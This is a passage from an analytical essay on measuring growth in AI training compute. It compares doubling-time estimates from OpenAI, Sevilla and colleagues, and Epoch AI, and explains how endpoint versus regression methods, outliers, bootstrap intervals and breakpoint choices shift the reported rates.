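| Systems | Period | Number of systems | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months | 2.3-fold |

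(The paper's conclusion gives 18 months for the first period, probably because someone calculated it from a slope rounded to 0.2 OOMs a year.)

The trend in the first period agrees with OpenAI's addendum. The change around 2010 is also clear, although the data show no sudden jump and don't establish the exact year. For all systems together, the doubling time is 5.6 months if the second period starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012.

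### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues think the earlier studies disagreed because they covered few systems and assumed that all of them followed one trend. They see two trends since late 2015. The computation used to train ordinary models continued to grow as before, while large companies began to train a few models with about a hundred times as much.

OpenAI's series began with AlexNet, on the lower trend, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, on the upper one, so the slope of a single line through both includes the gap between the trends as well as the growth along them. The lower trend rises by 0.63 OOMs a year, and a gap of two OOMs spread over the five years between the systems adds 0.40. The total of 1.03 OOMs a year gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost exactly what OpenAI found.

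The explanation works less well for Lyzhov's result. He compared AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which are both on the upper trend, where growth is slower. But even at that trend's doubling time of 9.9 months, training compute would have grown about ninefold between the two systems, rather than the 1.5-fold he found.

His comparison also depends on an outdated estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training computation. Epoch AI now lists the system at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 200 to 300 times less than the earlier studies assumed. With that figure, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, so growth did not stall between them. The growth rate from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero also falls, from about twelvefold to fourfold a year.

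The two figures for AlphaGo Zero probably measure different things. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into playing the games the system learned from. DeepMind then updated the largest version of the network using 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. At about 10¹¹ operations per position, the updates alone took 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the newer figure seems to exclude the compute used to play the games. Either definition is defensible, but mixing them in one series will create false jumps in compute.

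Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident that large-scale models form a separate trend. They chose the models by intuition and looked for a statistical rule afterwards. According to Epoch AI, the rule was that a model's training compute, on a logarithmic scale, had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window.

A rule like that will pick out some models even if all models follow a single trend. In a normal distribution, 22% of the points lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. In the team's data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of the 79 models (24%) counted as large-scale, which is about what a single, widely scattered group would produce.

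Training computation varies widely, even among models from the same year. The notable 2017 models in Epoch AI's current list range from 2.3 × 10¹⁵ to 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This 365,000-fold difference is larger than the whole increase OpenAI reported from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

The slower growth of the large models is uncertain as well. In another version of the analysis, which starts in 2016 and includes 19 large models, the doubling time is 10.7 months and could be as long as 25.6 months. The team also found no slowdown after September 2015 among models that set a new record for training compute.

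Some evidence still supports two trends. The computation used to train regular-scale models grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2016, as it would if the large models were a separate development. Large companies could also break from the old trend because they could afford to spend far more than universities. But budgets can vary continuously, so the companies' spending doesn't show that there are two distinct groups.

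### How Epoch AI defines the frontier

By May 2024, Epoch AI had training-compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. It had also adopted its top-ten definition of a frontier model. Under the old definition, a model had to stand out from others released around the same time.

| Models followed | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
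| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models, old definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7-fold | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Frontier models, running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, running top ten | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Language models, running top ten | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

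The second and third rows use the same data, so the new definition alone raised the growth rate from 3.7-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Over 14 years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 150.

The new definition probably gives a steeper line because it compares each model with everything that came before. In 2010 few systems had used much computation, so an ordinary model could enter the top ten. By 2024 only the very largest could. The old definition compared models with their contemporaries, so the frontier group stayed a similar distance above the average throughout.

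Epoch AI preferred the new definition because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. It also thought the resulting list matched what people mean by the frontier, though this is a matter of judgement, as the old threshold was. The choice of ten models has little effect on estimated growth, which stays between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for any number from five to 20.

The fourth row shows that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, out of this row because they distort the trend. A plausible explanation for the slowdown, according to Epoch AI, is that early experiments used far less computation than was available, so developers could expand quickly with small clusters of graphics chips, but beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

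Training computation for language models grew faster for a different reason. These models began well below the frontier and caught up with it around 2020. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's GPT-1 of June 2018 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Google's translation system had used two years before. Two years after GPT-1, GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much computation. No developer could have kept up that pace, and after mid-2020 training computation for the largest language models grew about as fast as it did for frontier systems as a whole.

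Tracking a single company adds little information. Epoch AI found that training computation grew 5.3-fold a year for OpenAI's top models, 4.9-fold for Google DeepMind's and 7.1-fold for Meta's. For OpenAI's five main GPT models alone, the rate was 10.9-fold, but with a 90% range from 4.0 to 62.6. Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold a year as the best summary of all its results.

### The trend in late 2026

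Epoch AI's newest figures are close to that recommendation. It estimates that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable models. For frontier language models, it estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold.

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier, or growth of about 4.2-fold a year.

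If the record had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, it would have reached nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI knows of no run that large. Developers may have stopped increasing the size of their runs so quickly, or they may have kept the larger ones secret.

Training runs have also been growing faster than the supply of chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of the world's AI chips has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of those chips' annual capacity rises by about half each year, which can continue only while the share is small.

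The definition of training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. They also use existing models to write training data, and train small models to imitate the outputs of larger ones.

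As with AlphaGo Zero's games, whoever estimates training compute has to decide whether to include this extra work. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model's training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own run is counted, and 16 times as much if the large model's training is included.

The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that models using less computation are less likely to meet its notability criteria or to be publicly documented. Their omission matters little for a list of the ten largest models, but it can raise the average computation for all models.

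### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said on the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training computation, ITHome reported. Models below 10²⁶ FLOP used less than a fifth of Grok 4's computation, and less than a fiftieth of what fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would imply by December 2026.

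When a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor the chips that trained it, both standard methods fail and a researcher may have to start from a remark about cost, so it isn't surprising that outsiders get such figures wrong. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's 2018 study, said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*.

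The table converts that remark into training compute, assuming that Anthropic rented NVIDIA H100 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

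All the assumptions are reasonable, but the highest result is more than eight times the lowest. This difference can affect whether legal requirements apply. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), and the table has results above and below that threshold. A 2025 US export rule, which the government later withdrew, set the corresponding threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

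The effect of overestimates on a growth rate depends on when they occur. If outsiders overestimated every model fivefold, the trend line would be too high but its slope would be correct. The early figures are much more reliable than the recent ones, because OpenAI published enough facts for anyone to calculate GPT-3's total, while most details of the newest models are secret.

Overestimating the compute of recent models makes the line too steep. Suppose the training compute of leading models rose 3,000-fold from 2020 to 2026, or 3.8-fold a year. If outsiders estimated the 2020 models correctly but the 2026 models five times too high, they would calculate a 15,000-fold increase, or about fivefold a year. The stated range of four- to sixfold may not allow for this. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated its ranges by repeatedly resampling the models and refitting the line. This measures how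 much the result depends on which models are in the sample, but not the effect of an error shared by many of the estimates.

Overestimates could also grow over time. Some models' abilities are public even when details of their training aren't, and an outsider might assume that a more capable model used more computation. If developers learn to get better results from the same amount of computation, that assumption will produce a larger overestimate every year. The estimates would then keep rising even if training runs had stopped growing.

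It is hard to tell how much of this applies to the published trend. Anthropic is only one of several leading developers. According to ITHome, McCandlish said that Anthropic couldn't see other developers' figures but believed its own training was more efficient. If he is right, the estimates for other companies may be much more accurate. In a series of the ten largest models, correcting the Claude estimates would partly replace some Claude models with larger ones from other developers.

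The announcement doesn't provide enough detail to correct the series, either. It gives an upper limit, not a total for each model, and it applies to "most" of the year's models without naming them. A researcher can lower any estimate that looks far too high, but can't tell whether a particular model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²⁵.

Even if Epoch AI's trend for the largest runs is accurate, it may no longer describe the most capable models. Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total use of computation could therefore grow quickly while its final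 training runs hardly grow.

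## Turning milestones into a yearly growth rate

Even when every milestone figure is right, the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Researchers mostly use one of two methods. The endpoint method finds the constant rate that would take the first system's figure to the last's and ignores everything between them. Log-linear regression fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the figures. For chess programs the two methods give 35% and 38% a year, but on shorter or patchier series their results can differ widely.

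### Endpoints and regression lines

The endpoint formula is:

yearly growth = (last / first)^(1/years) − 1

Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power of chess programs rose by a factor of 10⁸ between 1957 and 2019. Over 62 years, that is an annual growth factor of 10^(8/62) = 10^0.129 = 1.35, or 35% a year.

A regression uses the year *t* of each system and the logarithm *y* of its computing power. With a bar for an average, the slope in OOMs per year is:

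slope = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

For example, five machines built at ten-year intervals might have speeds of 10, 1,000, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 operations a second. The base-10 logarithms of these speeds are 1, 3, 3, 5 and 6, and their average is 3.6. The least-squares slope has a numerator of 120 and a denominator of 1,000, so it is 0.12 OOMs a year, or 32% annual growth. The endpoint method gives 5/40 = 0.125 OOMs a year, or 33%.

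For the 43 chess programs, the slope is 0.14, which gives the 38% growth rate. The difference from the endpoint rate of 35% means very little. The factor of 10⁸ is a round number. If the true exponent is between 7.5 and 8.5, the endpoint rate is between 32% and 37%. A typical chess program also lies a factor of six above or below the line. If the first and last programs are typical in this respect, the endpoint rate has a 95% range of about 24 to 46%, compared with 33 to 43% for the regression.

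BP's supercomputers show how an unusual first point affects the estimated growth rate. The company had about 100 billion FLOP/s in 1999 and 20 million billion in 2020, a 200,000-fold rise. The endpoint method gives 79% a year, and the regression gives 70%. If Thompson and colleagues counted years from 1999, their regression line starts at about 600 billion FLOP/s, so BP started far below the trend. The endpoint rate is higher because it includes BP's catch-up to that trend.

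The endpoint method also gives rates for two oil companies that Thompson and colleagues dropped from their analysis. ExxonMobil's computing power grew 83% a year from 1998 to 2019, and Chevron's grew 62% a year from 1991 to 2012. With only two figures for each company, we cannot tell whether either figure is typical.

### Why averaging yearly percentages goes wrong

A third method, taking the ordinary average of the yearly percentage changes, gives the wrong answer. If a quantity doubles one year and halves the next, the changes are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, though the quantity is back where it started.

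Estimates of growth in computing power are especially prone to this error because computing power tends to rise in steps. The weather series from Thompson and colleagues jumps whenever the US agency NOAA switches on a new supercomputer and rises a little when NOAA expands an old one. Suppose an agency buys a machine eight times as fast every five years and changes nothing in between. The yearly changes are 700%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which average 140%. The true yearly growth rate is 8^(1/5) − 1, or 52%.

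The ordinary average is too high whenever growth is uneven, and the error increases with the unevenness. If the natural logarithms of the yearly factors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the average factor is too large by a factor of about e^(*s*²/2). For example, if one chess program appeared each year, scattered around the trend as widely as the real ones are, the ratio between successive programs would vary so much that the average yearly factor would be about 41 (growth of 4,000% a year) instead of 1.38.

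Averaging the logarithms avoids the problem, but it uses no more information than the endpoint method. The logarithm of each intermediate figure is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last figures affect the result.

### The effect of a wrong figure

If the estimate for the last system is too high by a factor of *e*, the yearly growth factor over *T* years becomes:

(*e* × last / first)^(1/*T*) = *e*^(1/*T*) × (last / first)^(1/*T*)

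The true factor is therefore multiplied by *e*^(1/*T*). Underestimating the first system by the same factor has the same effect.

| Error in one endpoint | Change in the yearly factor over 6 years | Over 20 years | Over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Tenfold | 47% | 12% | 3.9% |
| Hundredfold | 115% | 26% | 8.0% |

If computation truly grows 38% a year, overestimating the last system tenfold raises the estimated rate to 43% in a 60-year series and to 103% in a six-year series. A rough guess about a 1950s computer therefore has little effect on the rate estimated from a long series, but the same error in a series that starts in 2020 can make the estimate useless.

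Regression can reduce the effect of a single error, but it needs many systems to do so. With *n* systems spread evenly over the period, an error in the last one shifts the slope by 6(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1)) times as much as it shifts the endpoint rate. For five systems that is 80%, so regression helps little. For 43 it is 13%, and a tenfold error over 60 years changes the yearly growth factor by only half a percent.

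Regression does not protect against many recent estimates being wrong in the same direction. If the figures for the last third of an evenly spread series are all too high by the same factor, the slope is off by a third more than the endpoint rate would be. A fivefold overestimate over six years raises the yearly factor by 31% with the endpoint method and by 43% with regression. The regression error is larger because the line tilts to fit all the bad figures, while the endpoint method uses only one of them. The overestimates of Claude's training compute that ITHome reported may be an error of this kind.

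Measuring growth over a long span reduces the effect of bad data but hides changes in the growth rate. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute rises from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to about 8 × 10²³ for the largest models of 2022. The endpoint rate over those 70 years is 89% a year, and a tenfold error at either end would change the annual growth factor by only 3%. But training compute grew by about 48% a year until 2010 and more than fourfold a year afterwards. An average taken across the wartime break in Nordhaus's data also hides a change in the growth rate.

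### Published figures that conflict

Thompson and colleagues give more than one total for each of their five fields. One accompanies the results for that field, and another appears in a later list comparing all five. The table converts both into yearly rates over the full span of the data. (For protein folding, the total in the third column comes from dividing the published figures for 2021 and 2015.)

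| Field | Span | Rise given with the results | Growth per year | Rise in the later list | Growth per year | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2019 | 10⁸ | 35% | 140 | 8% | 38% |
| Go | 1990–2018 | 10¹¹ | 147% | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 103% | 95% |
| Weather | 1956–2017 | nearly 10¹² | up to 57% | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 26% | 51% |
| Oil (BP) | 1999–2020 | 200,000 | 79% | 160,000 | 77% | 70% |
| Protein folding | 2015–2021 | 29,000 | 454% | 58,000 | 522% | 145% |

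Some of these conflicts, including the one between the two chess totals, may only reflect different starting dates. The later list has no dates, but the paper's conclusion refers to growth "since 1990". If the baseline is the chess programs of 1990, a 140-fold rise by 2019 is 19% a year. That rate is plausible because special-purpose chess machines were already far above the trend by 1990, and most later programs ran on ordinary hardware.

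However, no single starting date, including 1990, produces the whole range of 14 to 90% a year reported with the list for all five fields. The 14% can only be for chess, where a 140-fold rise at that rate would take 38 years and so would have begun around 1981. For protein folding, a 58,000-fold rise at 90% a year or less would take at least 17 years, but the data cover only six.

The starting date can't explain the discrepancy for Go, because both totals should begin in 1990. Thompson and colleagues describe the hundred billion-fold rise as "a doubling every year". Doubling every year for 28 years gives a factor of 2²⁸, or 268 million, which is close to the 390 million in the list. A hundred billion-fold rise at that rate would take more than 36 years. The simplest explanation is that someone wrote "billion" for "million", because a hundred million-fold rise over 28 years is 93% a year,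 almost exactly the regression rate. But the larger number could also be the ratio between the slowest and fastest machines in the data. The Go data are so scattered that a slow machine near the start and a fast one near the end could differ by 11 orders of magnitude while the trend rises by eight.

The weather figures are harder to reconcile. According to the text, NOAA's computing power grew "nearly a trillion-fold" from 1956 to 2017, or 48.2% a year, but 61 years of growth at that rate produce a factor of only 26 billion. The regression rate of 51.3% produces 95 billion. The actual total could be somewhat larger, because a regression line needn't pass through the first and last points. If the first machine was below the line and the last above it, each by the typical amount, the rise would be nearly 600 billion-fold. The 51.3% may therefore be compatible with "nearly a trillion", but the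 48.2% isn't if it is meant as the yearly equivalent of that total. The 1.6 million-fold rise in the list would match the regression if it started around 1983.

In protein folding, the published speeds for 2015 and 2021 differ by a factor of 29,000, described in the text as a fourfold increase each year. That factor works out to 5.5 a year over six years, or 4.3 over seven, so the calculation may have used the seven calendar years from 2015 to 2021 instead of the six intervals between them. The 58,000 in the list is almost exactly twice 29,000, for no obvious reason.

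Sevilla and colleagues published three doubling times for training compute before 2010: roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the results and 18 in the conclusion. The 18 comes from rounding. A doubling time of 21.3 months is a slope of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, which the results table rounds to 0.2, and 0.2 converts back to 12 × 0.301 / 0.2 = 18 months. A slope rounded to 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 14 to 24 months.

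The unrounded doubling time, 21.3 months, is the right one. Along the fitted line, training compute rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP over 58 years, a gain of 9.8 OOMs. With a doubling time of 18 months, the gain would have been about 60 times larger. "Roughly 20" is a fair description of 21.3, and is even closer to the 19.6 months the team found when it extended the first period through 2011.

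### All systems or only the record-setters

Researchers also have to decide which systems the line should describe. Sevilla and colleagues mostly fitted it to every milestone they had collected, but they also tried fitting it to only the record-setters, the systems that used more training compute than any before them. They warn that a few outliers can dominate such a series, which describes the most expensive projects better than it describes the field as a whole. But they also think the most compute-intensive models are the most likely to advance the frontier.

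Before 2010, it made almost no difference whether the doubling time was calculated from the ten record-setters (19.9 months) or all 19 systems (21.3 months). After 2016, the result depends on two programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In the data of the time, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much training compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within a year and held the record for almost four years.

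| Record-setters, 2016–2022 | Number | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
| Without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

Removing two systems raises the number from seven to nine, because four models that had been too small to beat AlphaGo Zero now count as records. One overestimated system in a record series therefore does damage twice: it adds a false point and keeps out true ones. (The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year when the two programs are included, where the table has 8.5 months. The table must also contain a misprint, since the 95% range for the series without them ends at 7.1 months, below its own median of 7.6.)

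Whether an outlier steepens or flattens a line depends on its position. In the regression formula, each system's influence on the slope is proportional to *t* − *t̄*, its distance from the average date. OpenAI's 2018 series ended soon after AlphaGo Zero, so the program pulled up the end of the line and steepened it. In a series from 2016 to 2022, the same program pulls up the early part and makes growth look slower. In a series from 2010 to 2024, it falls near the middle and has little effect on the slope. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3-fold a year among frontier models with or without the two programs.

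Epoch AI's newer estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute seems to exclude the compute used to play its training games. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero isn't the largest system of 2017, so it may be an outlier mostly because of how researchers counted its compute.

Sevilla and colleagues dropped any system whose training compute, on a log scale, was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published within a year and a half of it. They kept unusually large systems because they wanted to study them. The rule removed five systems. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of points lie that far below the average, which would be three of the 123 systems, so some of the five may have been part of the ordinary spread.

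Removing small systems makes growth look faster if most of them are recent, as systems from new fields tend to be. The effect can't be large, because even if all five removed systems came at the end of the 2010–2022 series and each was a thousand times below the trend line, putting them back would lengthen the doubling time only from 5.6 months to about 6.4.

Old, obscure systems are also missing because nobody kept good records of them. Sevilla and colleagues expect that a much larger dataset would add many low-budget experiments from recent years and few from the distant past. That would lower the recent end of the early trend and make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer.

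In one important case, the choice of dates affected the estimated doubling time more than the choice of systems did. OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems dated September 2012 to December 2017. Sevilla and colleagues found 3.7 months from 31 systems in the same period. Their main figure, 5.7 months, differs from OpenAI's largely because it covers systems up to 2022, so the separate trend for large models, their preferred explanation, isn't needed to explain the data.

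### Bootstrap intervals

Most recent studies calculate a range for the growth rate with the bootstrap method. From a list of, say, 72 models, a computer draws 72 at random, allowing repeats, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to the draw and records the slope. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the slopes form a 95% interval. If the result depends heavily on a few models, the slope changes a lot when a draw omits them, and the interval is wide.

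To allow for errors in the estimates, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every model's training compute by a random factor between ½ and 2 in each draw, with halving and doubling equally likely. They chose this range because estimates of the same model's compute by different methods had differed by about a factor of two.

The random factor changes the result very little. Its standard deviation is 0.17 orders of magnitude, so if models typically lie a factor of ten from the trend line, it widens the interval by about 1.5%. A range from ½ to 2 is probably too narrow for the oldest systems, for which OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right, but even a range from 1/10 to 10 would widen the interval by only 15%. These errors have little effect because each draw picks them independently, so they mostly cancel, whereas a shared error would not.

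The bootstrap can also produce nonsense when someone reports the wrong quantity. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends for 2009 to 2022 in different fields:

| Field | Systems | Slope, 95% range (OOMs per year) | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 months |
| Language | 36 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 months |
| Games | 13 | 0.0 to 1.1 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 months |
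| Other | 19 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 months |

A doubling time of −4.1 months would mean that compute halves every 4.1 months. Calculating a doubling time involves dividing by the slope, so the result rises without limit as growth slows towards zero, then jumps to a huge negative number when the slope turns slightly negative. Suppose five draws give slopes of −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1. The doubling times are −36, 36, 9, 4.5 and 3.3 months. When these are sorted by size, the draw in which compute shrank comes first, next to the one in which it grew fastest. Cutting off the top and bottom of the list therefore doesn't remove the most extreme growth rates.

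The range for games therefore includes some doubling times that the data rule out, such as one month, which would mean 4,000-fold growth a year when the slopes reach only about 13-fold. It also omits some that the data allow, such as ten years, since the slopes include zero growth. It would be better to report the result as anywhere from no growth to 13-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of at least 3.3 months with no upper limit.

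The central estimate of 4.5 months for games therefore has almost no support, even though many of the best-known milestones come from games. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that 13 systems are too few, that different games may need such different amounts of compute that they are effectively separate fields, or that researchers never advanced work on games as steadily as work on vision and language. The 13 systems also include both huge company projects and modest academic ones.

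### Choosing where the trend breaks

A researcher who thinks growth changed pace has to decide when, and can use evidence from outside the data to do so. Sevilla and colleagues started their second period in 2010, although many people date the rise of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to AlexNet in 2012. They point out that researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips since about 2006, that networks as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and that speech recognition specialists were adopting deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. Moving the break to 2012 hardly changes the doubling time for the second period.

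Another way is to have a computer try every possible date and keep the one that fits best. This is more objective, but a line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, and searching through many dates makes a lucky fit more likely. If someone tested 20 dates separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute dealt with this in several steps. It compared a straight line on the logarithmic scale with three alternatives: a line with a kink, where the slope changes but the two parts stay connected; a line with a jump, where the level may change too; and a curve that gets steadily steeper. For each kind of broken line it tried different dates, leaving at least ten models on each side, and chose the date with the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Apart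 from a constant, the score for *n* models is:

BIC = *n* ln(average squared error) + *k* ln *n*

Here *k* is the number of values the computer had to fit, and the second term penalizes complexity. With 333 models, each extra value adds 5.8 points to the penalty, so a break has to improve the fit by more than that to be worthwhile.

For all notable models since 2010, a line with a kink scored six points worse than a straight line. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on bootstrap draws, the line with a kink scored better in only 42% of them. The date of the kink ranged from November 2013 to October 2023, and the growth rate after it ranged from 3.9-fold to 107,000-fold a year. Such an implausibly high rate arises when the kink falls close to the end of the data. Over seven months, 107,000-fold a year amounts to only an 860-fold difference, and notable models from a single year can differ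 by much more than that.

For the running top ten the evidence for a break is much stronger. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded, the kinked line beat the straight one by 21 points and won in every draw. Its date is still uncertain, somewhere between October 2016 and August 2019, and the growth rate since then depends on two choices:

| Frontier models, growth per year after the break | Line with a kink | Line with a jump |
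|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Without them | 4.2-fold | 4.8-fold |

Epoch AI's main text cites 3.3-fold as the best fit when the two programs are included. But the line with a jump scored better on the same data, by 195 to 201, and a footnote says so. On that basis the rate with the programs is 4.4-fold, barely different from the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI prefers without them. The programs distort recent growth mainly when the two parts of the line have to meet, because the high points of 2017 then lift the start of the second part. (The study also labels some of its ranges 80% in one place and 90% in another. For a normal distribution, a 90% range is 1.28 times as wide as an 80% one.)

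A jump can make a pair of growth rates misleading in another way, as these results from Sevilla and colleagues show:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 months |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 months |

Growth was faster in each part than in the whole because the two lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold drop in December 2017. Multiplying the growth in the two parts without accounting for this drop would overestimate the total rise several hundredfold. The ranges for the two parts also overlap too much to establish a slowdown.

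Epoch AI also used cross-validation to test how well each kind of line predicted models it hadn't been fitted to. It divided the models into ten groups, fitted each kind of line to nine of them and measured the error on the tenth. For Google DeepMind's top models, a jump in January 2018 improved the BIC by 34 points but raised the error on unseen models from 1.37 to 1.50, and Epoch AI kept the straight line. For frontier models without the two AlphaGo programs, a kink in the line reduced the error only from 0.53 to 0.51. A change of pace around 2018 is therefore likely, but allowing for it hardly improves the estimate for any one model.

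The starting year of a series can affect the estimated growth rate as much as a break within the series. In another study of training compute, Epoch AI found that the speed of the chips behind the largest models grew 1.6-fold a year when the data began in 2017, but 1.4-fold when they began in 2018. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year for any starting year from 2017 to 2019.

A stricter test predicts later data using only earlier data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to AI models' capability scores rather than their training compute. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, then added one model to the data and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing any single model changed which curve performed best. To keep a burst of releases from looking like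 faster progress, it ran a version that filled in a value for every day between records.

Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Two separate lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest, described the trend better than a break at a particular date. Scores rose two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not give a precise rate.

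## Separating faster machines from larger budgets and better programs

A program can use more computation than its predecessor because chips became cheaper, its developers spent more on them, or it ran for longer. Better programming can also produce better results from the same computation. Chess developers spent less on hardware after Deep Blue, yet their programs kept getting stronger. In AI, larger budgets and longer runs account for most of the recent growth in training compute. Better methods and data have also reduced the computation needed for a given result, perhaps sixfold a year, though the margins of error on published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

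### Price-performance times spending

The speed of a machine depends on what a dollar buys and how many dollars its owner spends:

speed = speed per dollar × dollars spent on hardware

A training run on hardware that the developer owns has two more factors:

training compute = peak speed per dollar × dollars spent on hardware × running time × utilisation

When a developer rents chips by the hour, the price already covers running time, so training compute equals operations per dollar times dollars spent.

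Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If price-performance grows 40% a year and spending doubles every year, computation grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 a year, an increase of 180%.

Thompson and colleagues compare Deep Blue with AlphaGo and attribute the 7,500-fold increase in computation to chips that were 100 times better and 75 times as many processors. If a processor cost the same in 1997 and 2016, price-performance rose 100-fold (27% a year) and spending rose 75-fold (26% a year). But they give no prices for the two machines, and other growth rates for price-performance imply very different budgets.

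| Assumed growth in price-performance | Gain over 19 years | Spending on AlphaGo relative to Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 27% a year (100 times better chips at the same price) | 100-fold | 75 times |
| 48% a year (Thompson and colleagues' rate for chess systems) | 1,700-fold | 4.4 times |
| 55% a year (Nordhaus's rate for 1940–2001) | 4,100-fold | 1.8 times |

We can therefore infer little about spending from the total increase unless we know the prices. Price-performance must also be measured in the same unit as the computation, and a count of processors is not in the same unit as Nordhaus's standard operations or positions per second.

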